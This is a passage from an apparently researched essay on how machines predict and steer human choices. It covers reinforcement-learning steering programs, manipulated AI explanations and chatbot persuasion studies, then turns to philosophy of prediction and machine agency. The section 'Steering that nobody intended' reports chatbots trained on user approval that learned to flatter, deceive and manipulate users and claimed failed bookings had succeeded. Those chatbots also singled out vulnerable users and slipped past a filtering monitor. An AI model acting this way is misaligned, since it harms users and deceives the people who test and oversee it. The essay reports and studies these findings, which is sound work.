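Each program lost most of its advantage over 50% when it faced the wrong kind of player. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019), by Dan and Loewenstein, who devised the task with the 25 rewards, reports the same result in simulations. A program trained to steer a Q-learner got it to choose the target 70% of the time, but a program trained on a different theory of choice got a Q-learner to do so only 52% of the time. For schedules of rewards fixed in advance, the figures were 64% and 53%. Putting all the target's rewards at the start and all the other option's at the end got 55%, so a precise but wrong model did slightly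 worse than a rule of thumb.

The program was also less successful with people (70%) than with the network that imitated them (76.4%). Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people who supplied the training data may have differed from those who played later. The researchers also kept their networks small, partly because a steering program pushes players into situations that were rare or absent in the training data, where predictions are less reliable.

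### More mistakes, and misplaced trust

In a second game, players had to press the space bar when they saw one shape, such as an orange circle, and do nothing when they saw another. The first shape appeared in 90% of the 350 trials, so people got into the habit of pressing. The steering program chose when the rare shape appeared, and its objective was to cause as many mistakes as possible. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the network on data from 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order.

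The 139 people who faced the program made 11.7 mistakes on average, about 23% more than the 9.5 made by those who saw a random order. Only the order differed between the two groups. The program received no information about individual players' actions, so it couldn't adapt to them. It put more of the rare shapes late in the game, when people made more mistakes, but it didn't bunch them all together, because players would then have had to stay alert for only a short time.

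In the third game, which was about trust, a human played an investor and the steering program played a trustee. In each of ten rounds, the investor received 20 units of money and could send any part of it to the trustee. The experimenters tripled what she sent, and the trustee decided how much to give back. If she sent 10 units, the trustee received 30, and if it returned 10, both finished the round with 20.

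To get training data, Dezfouli and colleagues had 232 people invest with a trustee whose repayments were random. A shop's old records lack this randomness, which is important. If the trustee had repaid more to investors who were already generous, the network might have learned to treat their generosity as an effect of the repayments. Random repayments showed how people respond to what the trustee does, which premise 3 requires.

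The researchers then trained two steering programs against the same network. One was trained to earn as much as possible. It made large repayments early, then cut them sharply, and paid back nothing in the last round. When an investor sent very little at the start, it returned up to 75% to encourage her to send more. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than the random trustee had.

The other program was meant to produce a fair result. It got no reward until the last round, when it lost a point for every unit of difference between the two players' total earnings. It also repaid a lot early on to win the investor's trust, but later repaid in proportion to what she sent. When 155 new people played with it, the difference in earnings was smaller than with either the random trustee or the program that maximised its own earnings.

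The two programs therefore used one model of human choice for opposite ends, as premise 4 allows. It is less clear how much we can infer about decisions that matter, such as choosing a job or a house, because players received only 40 cents for taking part and about a cent for each success. The experiments show that steering can work on strangers, but the size of the effect is specific to these games.

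### A rule that needed no trained model

Dan and Loewenstein had announced a competition to find the best way of steering people in the task with two options and 25 rewards for each. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem won with a rule they wrote by hand, rather than a trained network. They started from the idea that people like regular patterns, and described their entry in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (2025).

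Under this rule, the target gave a reward on every second click at first, then on every third, fourth and fifth, so a player who stayed with it could keep discovering the next pattern. If she tried the other option, the pattern stopped and resumed only after she had settled on the target again. The program assigned the other option's rewards to moments when it was also rewarding the target, or left them until the end. The 262 people who played against two versions of this program chose the target 69.8% of the time on average.

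This is almost exactly what Dezfouli and colleagues achieved with their network, although the samples were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The steering still depended on a prediction of how people would respond, but the designers made that prediction themselves. A machine that learns its own response model has an advantage over human designers only if it can steer people in many settings, or steer many individuals, without a psychologist thinking about each one.

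The steering also cost the players money. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average, while the others found 24.6. The difference is only about three and a half cents, but the players were trying to earn as much as they could.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues warn that choices made in the laboratory may not reflect real decisions. They compare their result with evidence on "nudges", changes in how choices are presented that are meant to influence people without restricting their options. Their program had a large effect, 1.16 standard deviations. A meta-analysis they cite put the average effect of nudges at 0.04, almost nothing, after allowing for journals' tendency to publish positive results. A supermarket can't control everything its customers see, and they have other things on their minds.

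### Changing the explanation

People now often make decisions with advice from a computer, and the advice may come with an explanation. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) tested whether someone could steer these decisions by changing only the explanation.

One task was to judge from a short profile whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. A computer gave its own answer, along with a score for how much each feature, such as education or weekly hours, had supposedly contributed to it. The other tasks were to judge whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was biased, and whether a text was toxic.

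Li and Yin first collected decisions from 272 people across the four tasks. For each task, they trained a small network to predict people's decisions from the case, the computer's answer and the scores. The networks were right 65% to 79% of the time. The researchers then picked the decision they wanted and adjusted the scores, step by step, until the network predicted that people would make it. The altered scores still had to support the computer's original answer when added together, so they wouldn't openly contradict it.

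In one experiment, the researchers tried to make people's decisions discriminatory. In the income task, they tried to make people judge that men earned more than $50,000 and women didn't. They measured unfairness by comparing errors between the two groups, such as how often people mistook low earners for high earners. People who saw the altered scores made significantly more unfair decisions about income and reoffending than people who saw ordinary explanations. With biased text, the difference appeared in a different kind of error, and with toxic text it was only marginally significant.

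Li and Yin then used the same networks to make people more accurate. They combined human and computer judgements to estimate the right answer in each case, and altered the scores to lead people towards it. Accuracy improved in every task except the one on toxic text, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

Participants rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the ordinary ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally don't notice anything wrong. The ratings are indirect evidence, because someone could doubt an explanation and still give it an average score. Explanations are supposed to help people judge whether to trust the advice, but these ratings suggest that people can read a false one without becoming suspicious.

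Language models have since made it possible to steer people without first fitting a model to their choices. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to a neutral AI agent or to one of two manipulative ones. In financial decisions, 35.8% of those with the neutral agent moved towards a harmful option, compared with 62.3% of those whose agent had only a manipulative objective. For emotional decisions, such as how to resolve a conflict, the figures were 12.8% and 42.3%. An agent that also had a set of established psychological strategies was no more effective, presumably because the language model had already learned enough about how people respond.

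### Steering that nobody intended

In all these experiments, somebody gave the program an objective that required steering. A chatbot can also learn to steer people when its designers only want it to be useful. Companies train chatbots partly on users' approval, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. This training makes the kinds of reply that earn approval more common, whether they earn it by being useful or by flattering the user.

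Suppose that 98% of users approve of an honest reply with probability 0.70 and of a flattering one with probability 0.60. The other 2% also approve of an honest reply with probability 0.70, but of a flattering one with probability 0.95. A chatbot that flatters everyone gets an average approval of 0.607, compared with 0.70 for an honest one. But if it can recognise the 2% from what they write, and flatters only them, it gets 0.705. The gain is small, but training can build on it over millions of conversations.

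Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models could learn this kind of targeting. They trained models to win approval from simulated users in settings such as therapy and booking travel. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users, for example by encouraging harmful habits or claiming that a failed booking had succeeded. When only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise them and behaved normally with most of the others. The experiment didn't show how common such targeting is, because the users were themselves language models and the models being trained were small by today's standards.

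Targeting also makes the problem hard to find. If a chatbot misbehaves with 2% of users, a tester who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no misbehavior. Williams and colleagues tried using another language model to filter out manipulative replies during training. This helped in some cases, but in others the models learned subtler manipulation that got past the filter.

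Flattery soon became a problem outside the laboratory. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because it was too agreeable. According to OpenAI, one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which weakened the signal that had been keeping flattery in check.

Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that eleven chatbots endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated the flattering replies as better and were more inclined to use the chatbot again. Training chatbots on users' approval would therefore tend to reward replies that make people less willing to settle their conflicts.

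A chatbot trained in this way does not need to predict how each user will respond, because training has already favoured the replies that worked on users. It may therefore have no separate model of users' responses to inspect. Premise 4 describes a machine that predicts and then chooses, but training can produce much the same behaviour without those two steps.

### People who refuse to be predictable

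The people in these experiments did not know what the machine predicted, and they might have acted differently if they had. The strongest version of this objection is that a person determined to be unpredictable can make prediction impossible, which would defeat premise 3 for that person.

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, tried to prove this for a "contrapredictive" chooser, someone who wants above all to prove predictions about her wrong. She must value surprising the predictor more than the difference between her best and worst options. Tomas would be contrapredictive about wine if having it made him £3 better off and surprising the shop were worth £4 to him.

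Such a chooser could toss a coin to decide between two options, and the predictor would then be right half the time. If she chose at random among n options, he would be right with probability 1/n. But Scriven argued that she can do better if she knows everything the predictor knows and has time to work out what follows from it. Suppose his information implies that she will go left. She works this out and goes right. If he allows for this and predicts that she will go right, she works that out too and goes left. Whatever he predicts, she can reach the same prediction and do something else, so his information can't lead him to a correct prediction.

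Scriven thought that in this case the predictor could not make a correct prediction, even in secret. He wrote, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." His claim goes further than the familiar point that announcing a prediction can make it false, a problem the predictor could avoid by keeping quiet.

A year later, Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, replied that the proof tacitly assumes that the predictor and the chooser can both finish their calculations. But the predictor has to work out the result of the chooser's calculation, which includes working out the result of his, so the more calculation one of them can do, the more the other needs to do.

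Suppose each needs a million more steps than the other has available. If she can do 5 million steps, he needs 6 million. If he has 6 million, she needs 7 million and can't finish, so she never learns the prediction and it can come true. If she has 7 million, he needs 8 million, and without them he can only guess. Each can beat a given opponent with enough computing power, but no pair of amounts lets both finish. Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to think that real requirements would be any more compatible.

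Lewis and Richardson also considered a chooser with no limit on how long she can calculate. If the predictor has no limit either, and neither can finish before the other, both will calculate forever. They did not accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle. They agreed that for any given predictor there could be some chooser whom he can't predict, but this is weaker than Scriven's claim that there could be a chooser whom nobody can predict.

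The reply matters in practice because an exploiter usually has far more computing power than its target, as well as data the target has never seen. Few people meet Scriven's other condition either, which is that they want to be unpredictable. The players who faced the guessing machines of 1953 wanted to be unpredictable because that was how they won, but someone buying fish usually has little reason to care about that.

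### Forecasts that survive publication

Even a published prediction can come true. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani in a separate paper, showed that a forecaster can sometimes allow for the effect of his own forecast. Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a poll, or if the published poll showed a tie. Some voters like to support whoever is behind, so the more support a poll gives her, the less she gets:

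actual share = 0.60 − 0.4 × (published share − 0.50)

If the pollster publishes 60%, she gets 56%, and the forecast is wrong. But if he publishes 57.1%, she gets 57.1%. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. He could find it by trial and error if the same situation recurred. After publishing 60% and seeing 56%, he could publish 56%, which would produce 57.6%, and then publish 57.6%, which would produce 57.0%.

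A fixed point must exist whenever the result changes smoothly with the forecast. If the pollster publishes 0%, the result can't be lower than the forecast, and if he publishes 100%, it can't be higher. So some forecast from 0% to 100% must equal the result it produces.

Scriven's chooser escapes prediction because her response jumps between two options. She goes right if the prediction is "left" and left if it is "right". He thought she could defeat predictions of frequencies too. If someone predicts that she will choose from one half of her options r% of the time, she can do so (100 − r)% of the time. But under this rule, a prediction of 50% comes true. To defeat every prediction, she would need a rule with a jump, such as always choosing from that half if the prediction is below 50% and never if it is 50% or more.

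There may also be several fixed points, meaning forecasts that could each come true if published, and then whoever publishes the forecast can steer people by choosing between them. If depositors hear that a bank is safe, they leave their money in it and it survives, but if they hear that it is about to fail, they may all withdraw their money and cause the failure. Someone who would profit from the failure therefore has a reason to predict it.

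### Secrecy, practice and warnings

An exploiter usually doesn't need to reveal its predictions. The shop can estimate a 0.30 probability that Tomas will buy wine and act on that estimate without showing it to him. Scriven conceded that we can predict a contrapredictive chooser if she is wrong about what we know, her mistake leads her to expect a definite prediction, and we can work out how she will respond to that prediction. A salesman who says "I don't suppose you'd dare" uses this method by announcing one prediction and acting on another.

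Acting on a secret prediction can reveal it. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurer turns down a driver with a terrible record. The driver learns from the refusal that the insurer expects him to have another accident, and he may then drive more carefully and avoid one. A customer who keeps seeing advertisements for baby clothes can also work out what somebody has predicted about her. But a response model trained on how people react to such advertisements will already include some of this effect.

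In the competition, the winning program's influence grew through most of the 100 choices, even as players gained practice. After each choice, players learned what reward their chosen option had given but not what the other would have given, so they had little chance to discover what they were missing. Experience helps more when people can see what they lose through a habit. The economist John List reported in 2003 that inexperienced traders of sports memorabilia were reluctant to exchange an item they had just received for another of similar value, while experienced traders showed little of this reluctance.

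Warnings may not help much either, because people who know that someone is trying to steer them may still not know what they would have chosen otherwise. In a 2015 study by the economist George Loewenstein and colleagues, people filled in forms about the medical care they would want at the end of their lives, with one answer already selected. Telling them that the preselected answer might influence them did little to reduce its effect.

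Players who knew how a program worked could do better, just as someone who keeps track of Shannon's machine can beat it. Those who knew only that the program was trying to steer them could still choose by tossing a coin. In the competition, they would then have chosen the target only half the time and earned 25 rewards on average, about as many as players facing the winning program earned. A coin is less useful when people care which option they get, as when choosing a birthday dinner, because it may pick a dish they don't want.

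## Persuasion in conversation and knowledge of the person

Suppose a council wants Tomas to support a toll on a bridge. It could send someone who knows he hates getting home late to his daughter and will tell him how much faster the traffic will move. Or it could send someone who knows nothing about him but has twenty arguments for the toll and time to get through them all. Only the first persuader depends much on knowing Tomas's purposes. Chatbots have become very good at persuading people, and recent experiments give some evidence about which of the two they resemble.

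### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging typed messages with a persuader. They were not told whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured persuasion against a control group that had chatted with an AI about something neutral.

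| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinions | The AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

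The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which policies to argue about, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before the second experiment, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them, and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily have been due to chance.

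The AI's lead of 4.6 points on a 100-point scale is more than half of the debaters' whole effect. The AI led on all ten policies. The researchers also divided the people being persuaded into 49 groups, and the AI's lead was significant in 45 of them. Because its method worked on nearly every group, it probably doesn't depend much on who is being persuaded.

In the fourth experiment, the human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. After the conversation, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

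### Slowing the chatbot down

The AI wrote 294 words per message and began sending them in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore limited one version of the AI to the debaters' message length and speed. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error of less than two points.

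This result matters most for explaining how chatbots persuade. If the AI had been winning because it understood each person better, it should have kept some of its lead when it wrote less, since a persuader can express that kind of insight in 50 words. Slowing it down mainly reduced the information it gave, from about 37 factual claims per conversation to about 12. People's ratings of its arguments, and of how much they had learned, fell by nearly 12 points, while their sense that it understood them fell by about 7.

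The experiment doesn't completely separate information from insight, because a short message has less room for either. But other results suggest that information matters more. Across the groups of humans and versions of the AI, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and once the researchers adjusted for it, they found no clear difference between humans and AI. In most of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on facts.

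Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations of why more claims persuade more people. One is that a longer list is more likely to include the argument a particular person is most open to. Suppose only one of the council's twenty arguments would move Tomas. A persuader who has time for three, chosen at random, has a 15% chance of including it. One who uses all twenty is certain to include it without knowing which one it is, so quantity can substitute for knowledge of the person.

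The AI may also have relied on a purpose most people share, holding opinions that fit the facts, since facts would do little to persuade people who didn't care about that. But the people in these experiments were bad at telling true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. A machine can therefore use someone's wish to be well informed to mislead her, without knowing anything else about her.

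### Giving the persuader personal data

A more direct test gives the same machine information about some people but not others. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans debate topics such as school uniforms with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The researchers compared the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate.

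| Opponent | Odds compared with a human without the facts |
|---|---|
| Human with the facts | 15.7% lower |
| GPT-4 without the facts | 21.9% higher |
| GPT-4 with the facts | 81.2% higher |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the 81.2% as the effect of personalisation, but that comparison both replaces a human with GPT-4 and adds the facts. The effect of the facts alone is the difference between the two versions of GPT-4, a 48.7% increase in the odds. The original paper reported this difference as significant. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported that they had made a calculation error and that the difference was not significant (*Author Correction*, 2026). The plausible range runs from a decrease of 2.9% to an increase of 127.6%, so the facts may have helped a great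 deal or not at all.

An earlier set of studies, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), found a clearer benefit. Across 1,788 participants, messages that ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than messages it had not personalised.

The largest test found that personalisation had only a small effect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. They tried three kinds of personalisation. The simplest added a person's initial opinion, and her reasons for it, to the model's instructions. The other two used this information, along with facts such as her age, education and party, to train the model or select its replies. Personalisation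 increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

Other changes mattered more. A model told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in how far they moved opinions. Two of the strategies most focused on the listener worked less well than the simple instruction to be persuasive. In one, the model first drew out the person's views and listened to them, and in the other it appealed to the person's moral values.

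### Why the experiments disagree

Chance may explain part of the disagreement. Salvi and colleagues had 50 debates in each of their twelve conditions, so their estimate is compatible with an effect as small as the one in the larger study.

Knowing the person may also help more when there is less room to argue. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences in each of three stages, so it had to choose its points. If knowing Tomas's age and job rules out half of the council's twenty arguments, a persuader with time for three has a 30% chance of using the right one, up from 15%. A persuader with time for all twenty would use the right one even without that knowledge. Salvi and colleagues found no difference in writing style between the two versions of GPT-4 and suspect that the personal facts affected which issues it raised, which fits this explanation.

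People also reveal things about themselves as they talk, so information collected in advance should help a model more when the conversation reveals less. In the British experiments, people discussed their own opinions, so even a model with no personal data could learn what they thought from their replies. Salvi and colleagues assigned people a side at random, and someone who has to defend school uniforms may say little about what she thinks of them. The people who read ChatGPT's personalised messages said nothing before the message arrived.

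None of these experiments varied both message length and the personal data available to the persuader, so they don't show whether knowing the person matters more when messages are shorter.

### Predicting the effect of each reply

A chatbot told to be persuasive may simply be writing the kind of text that persuasive people write, without predicting anyone's response. But in 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues also built a system that works almost exactly as premise 4 describes.

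Researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a conversation would change a person's mind. At each turn of a new conversation, a second model wrote at least twelve possible replies, and the first model selected the one it predicted would be most persuasive. The shop chose between wine and cake in the same way, by predicting which would bring more profit.

The method added 2.3 points to the effect of two freely available models. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o that was much larger and more expensive. With models that companies had already trained heavily, the gain averaged only 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that those models may write replies too similar for choosing among them to matter much.

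The selected replies were also slightly less accurate, and the share of the freely available models' claims rated as true was 2.2 percentage points lower. The objective did not reward accuracy, so nothing in it prevented this drop.

Premise 4 therefore holds in conversation, at least for small changes of opinion. But the predictor did almost as well with only what was on the screen, improving by less than a point when the researchers also gave it people's personal data. The studies of digital twins suggest that this is partly because language models are still poor at using a person's record to predict how she will differ from other people.

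### When saying more backfires

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) designed a game in which a persuader has to know which facts to leave out. The persuader wants a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The target cares about three things, such as the safety of AI and the speed of its development, and doesn't know four of the nine facts about how the proposals affect them. If she learns two particular missing facts, she will choose the persuader's proposal, but if she learns all four, she will choose a different one.

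The first target was a simple program that followed its assigned values perfectly and answered questions honestly, but gave no information unless asked. The persuader could see the program's information and values in one version and had to ask about them in the other.

| Target | Persuader | Success when he had to ask | Success when he could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Human | 29% | 22% |
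| Program | o3, an OpenAI model from 2025 | 6% | 65% |
| Person with assigned values | Human | 34% | 35% |
| Person with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| Person with her own values | Human | 37% | 54% |
| Person with her own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |

Against the program, o3 disclosed too many facts. When it had to ask for the information it needed, it disclosed facts an average of 5.3 times per game, compared with 2.5 for human persuaders, who asked more questions first. It seems to have been bad at getting that information, since it did very well once the researchers supplied it.

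Yet o3 persuaded real people about half the time in the second experiment, even though it asked them fewer than one question every two games. People are easier to persuade than the program because they volunteer what they want. They may also go along with a persuader when two options look equally good, whereas the program always kept its first choice. The people with assigned values almost never chose worse than the program would have, and sometimes chose better, so poor judgment alone doesn't explain why they were persuaded.

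Moore and colleagues conclude that a machine can persuade people without planning around their mental states. But the last column suggests that knowing those states can still help. When o3 could see people's survey answers about their own values, it succeeded in 94% of games. That figure comes from only 18 games, and the improvement over games in which it had to ask was no longer significant when the researchers relaxed their rules for excluding games. Still, it makes sense that knowledge of the person would help more here than in an ordinary political argument, because the persuader has to decide which facts to hide, as a salesman often does.

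### Guilt, fear and false urgency

A machine could also use weaknesses that many people share. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tested its model Gemini 3 Pro for this with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, or read cards that also favoured one side. The researchers gave one version of the model a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt and fear or false claims of urgency. They gave another version the hidden goal without those instructions and told it not to deceive.

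In the policy conversations, the first version used these tactics in 30.3% of its messages and the second in 8.8%. Both changed opinions more than the cards did, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions. In finance, people who had talked to either version were more likely to stake a bonus on their chosen investment than those who had read the cards. The manipulative version was better, however, at strengthening beliefs about investments and at reversing people's preferences between supplements.

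Manipulative tactics therefore sometimes help, but a machine can change what people do with their money without relying heavily on them. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. A model that predicts how people respond in one place may need new data before it works in another, even if it only has to predict how the average person responds.

### After the conversation

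The persuasive effects of conversation fade over months. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In September 2026 they went back to the people who had talked to debaters, canvassers and newer AI systems, and 2,782 of them rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. When people who had been asked to donate received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

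One conversation is thus a weak way to make a lasting change to someone's politics, though a brief effect can be enough to get a sale or a donation. The participants were also paid volunteers who exchanged typed messages with a stranger. Outside an experiment, many people would not spend 14 minutes reading an argument about a policy, and human persuaders might do better face to face or with people who already trust them.

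Someone who uses an assistant for twenty minutes a day spends as much time with it in a year as in about 520 of these conversations. The assistant can repeat an argument before its effect fades, and it can wait for an evening when the user is tired. The user may also come to trust it as they would an acquaintance. Hackenburg and colleagues name repeated conversations as a subject for future research, and their results can't show whether the effects would build up or whether people would learn to ignore the arguments.

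Over long use, an assistant could also learn what persuades a particular person, though perhaps slowly. Suppose Tomas accepts 30% of suggestions that mention his daughter and 20% of those that mention the price. By the usual experimental standards, the assistant would need to try each kind about 290 times to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At one suggestion a day, that would take 19 months, and what persuades him might change in that time. If the rates were 60% and 10%, about ten tries of each would be enough. The persuasive advantage of long use therefore depends on how strongly people differ in what persuades them and how long those differences last.

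Researchers could measure how much knowledge of a person adds to an assistant's influence by giving some people an assistant that remembers them and others the same assistant with its memory wiped every night. Both would have the same hidden objective, and after a year the researchers would compare how far each group's choices had moved towards it.

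## The objection from the first-person perspective

An assistant that got to know its user for a year might change how she votes and what she buys. On one view it would still not have done anything to her, because doing something requires an intention and no machine can have one. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, gave a short argument for this:

- An agent must be able to form intentions.
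- Forming intentions requires an irreducible first-person perspective.
- Machines lack an irreducible first-person perspective.
- So machines are not agents.

A first-person perspective is the ability to think of oneself as oneself, without using a name or description. It is irreducible if thinking of oneself under a name or description cannot replace it.

Baker treats the claim about agents as a definition, and adds that an agent needn't put its intentions into words. She connects intentions with the first person through Hector-Neri Castañeda, who held that to intend something is to think, with endorsement, a thought such as "I shall do A". If Jones intends to go home, he has to think of going home as something he himself will do, not just something that somebody who happens to be Jones will do. Even when an intention seems to be about someone else, as when Jake intends Dan to go home, Baker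 suggests that Jake intends to do something himself, such as telling Dan to go. Intentions also depend on beliefs about oneself. Woodrow Wilson could intend to make the world safe for democracy only if he believed that he could influence other nations and that the outcome wasn't already fixed regardless of what he intended.

Most of her paper defends the claim that machines lack this perspective. For the sake of argument, she allows that computers have thoughts in a weak sense, as internal states with content, but she denies that any of these thoughts is about the computer in the way Jones's thought is about Jones.

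### The shopper with the torn sack

The best-known example of such a thought comes from the philosopher John Perry's 1979 paper *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*. Perry describes following a trail of sugar up one supermarket aisle and down the next, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with each trip round the counter. Finally he realised that the sack was in his own cart.

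Perry had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. But as Sider points out in *Perry on the Essential Indexical*, his beliefs must have changed at the end, because he stopped following the trail. He now had a belief he would express as "I am making a mess". Believing "John Perry is making a mess" would not explain why he stopped, since he could believe that and keep walking if he had forgotten his own name. Philosophers call words like "I", "here" and "now" indexicals, because what they refer to depends on who uses them, and where and when. Perry argued that we can't always replace them with names or descriptions when we explain what people do.

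Baker makes the same point with a story about J. Johnson, a New York millionaire. Kidnappers hit him on the head and leave him in Vermont. He forgets who he is and finds work on a sheep farm. He reads about the missing millionaire, so he believes that J. Johnson is wealthy but not that he himself is. Then he wins the lottery and reads that Johnson's businesses have collapsed. Now he believes that he himself is wealthy but that J. Johnson isn't. He can hold either belief without the other, so they are different beliefs, even though both are about him.

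She thinks no such gap can arise in a computer. When a refrigerator defrosts itself, it is only defrosting a refrigerator that happens to be itself, and she thinks the same is true of a computer that scans itself.

She also argues that nobody could program a computer to have a first-person perspective, because a program works by rules and no rule leads from facts about oneself to a thought about oneself as oneself. Oedipus knew that somebody had killed Laius at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, but he didn't conclude that he was Laius's killer. If no rule exists for taking this step even for people who already think of themselves as "I", she reasons, no rule could give a machine the ability in the first place.

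Baker's remaining argument is that a computer could make a mistake with "I" that nobody thinking in the first person could make. If Smith says "I have heartburn", she may be having a mild heart attack, but she can't be wrong about whose condition she is describing. Suppose that a computer called Q answers questions about itself and another computer, R. It uses both names correctly, but whenever it uses "I", it gives the facts about R. Baker concludes from this that a computer's "I" is just another name.

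### Could a machine acquire a perspective?

The argument about mistakes is weak, because using the wrong word is different from having the wrong thought. A two-year-old who wants milk may say "You want milk", copying what his mother says to him. He uses the wrong pronoun, but he hasn't mistaken himself for his mother. Q's answers might similarly come from a fault in how it selects words.

In *Machine Intentions*, Berkich (2018) attacks the argument about rules. He compares Baker's idea of a machine to a toy car whose route depends on the notches somebody has cut in a plastic disk. But many machines take in information through sensors and learn by trial and error, and some write new programs, so they aren't limited to what a programmer put in. Turing suggested in 1950 that engineers might build something like a child's mind and then educate it.

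This corrects Baker's picture of programming, but it doesn't refute her, because a machine that learns still follows rules for learning. In *Baker's Argument* (Texas A&M University - Corpus Christi), another version of his critique, Berkich says the important question is whether a first-person perspective can result from small, precise steps. He thinks nobody has any idea how to answer it.

Baker's later work makes it harder to be confident that the answer is no. In *Naturalism and the First-Person Perspective*, she has no doubt that something in her brain makes first-person thoughts possible, or that this capacity evolved. She is arguing against Thomas Metzinger, who holds that there are no selves, only systems running models of themselves that they can't recognise as models. She objects that a scientific theory could at most give necessary and sufficient conditions for producing first-person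 thoughts, and could never replace those thoughts. She may be right, but an engineer would need only the conditions. Nobody can deduce how to balance on a bicycle from a book of mechanics, and Oedipus couldn't deduce who he was from facts about the killer, but children still learn to ride bicycles and come to think of themselves as "I".

It is also unclear what would count as evidence that a machine had acquired a first-person perspective. In the same later paper, Baker says that being able to express one's thoughts in sentences such as "I hope that I won't be late" is conclusive evidence of one. Any chatbot can produce such sentences, but in 1981 she had written that a machine's use of "I" is no better evidence of a perspective than its use of "pain" is of feelings. The two claims are compatible if the sentences count only when they express thoughts, but it is unclear whether a chatbot's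 sentences do.

### Acting without "I"

Some of Baker's critics deny that an agent needs this kind of perspective. Berkich prefers Donald Davidson's account of intention, which doesn't mention "I". On that account, someone acts with an intention if his beliefs and wants cause the action in the right way. The words "in the right way" rule out lucky accidents. Suppose Smith wants to go to London, England, and boards a plane marked "London" that is bound for London, Ontario. If a hijacker diverts it to England, Smith gets where he intended to go, but only by accident.

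Baker could reply that Smith still has to believe that he himself will get to England by boarding the plane. Berkich answers that the belief must be about Smith, but need not be one he would express with "I". He adds that a caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree" before escaping from a sabre-toothed tiger would lose precious seconds. This example does little to weaken Baker's position, because Baker never required an agent to put the thought into words.

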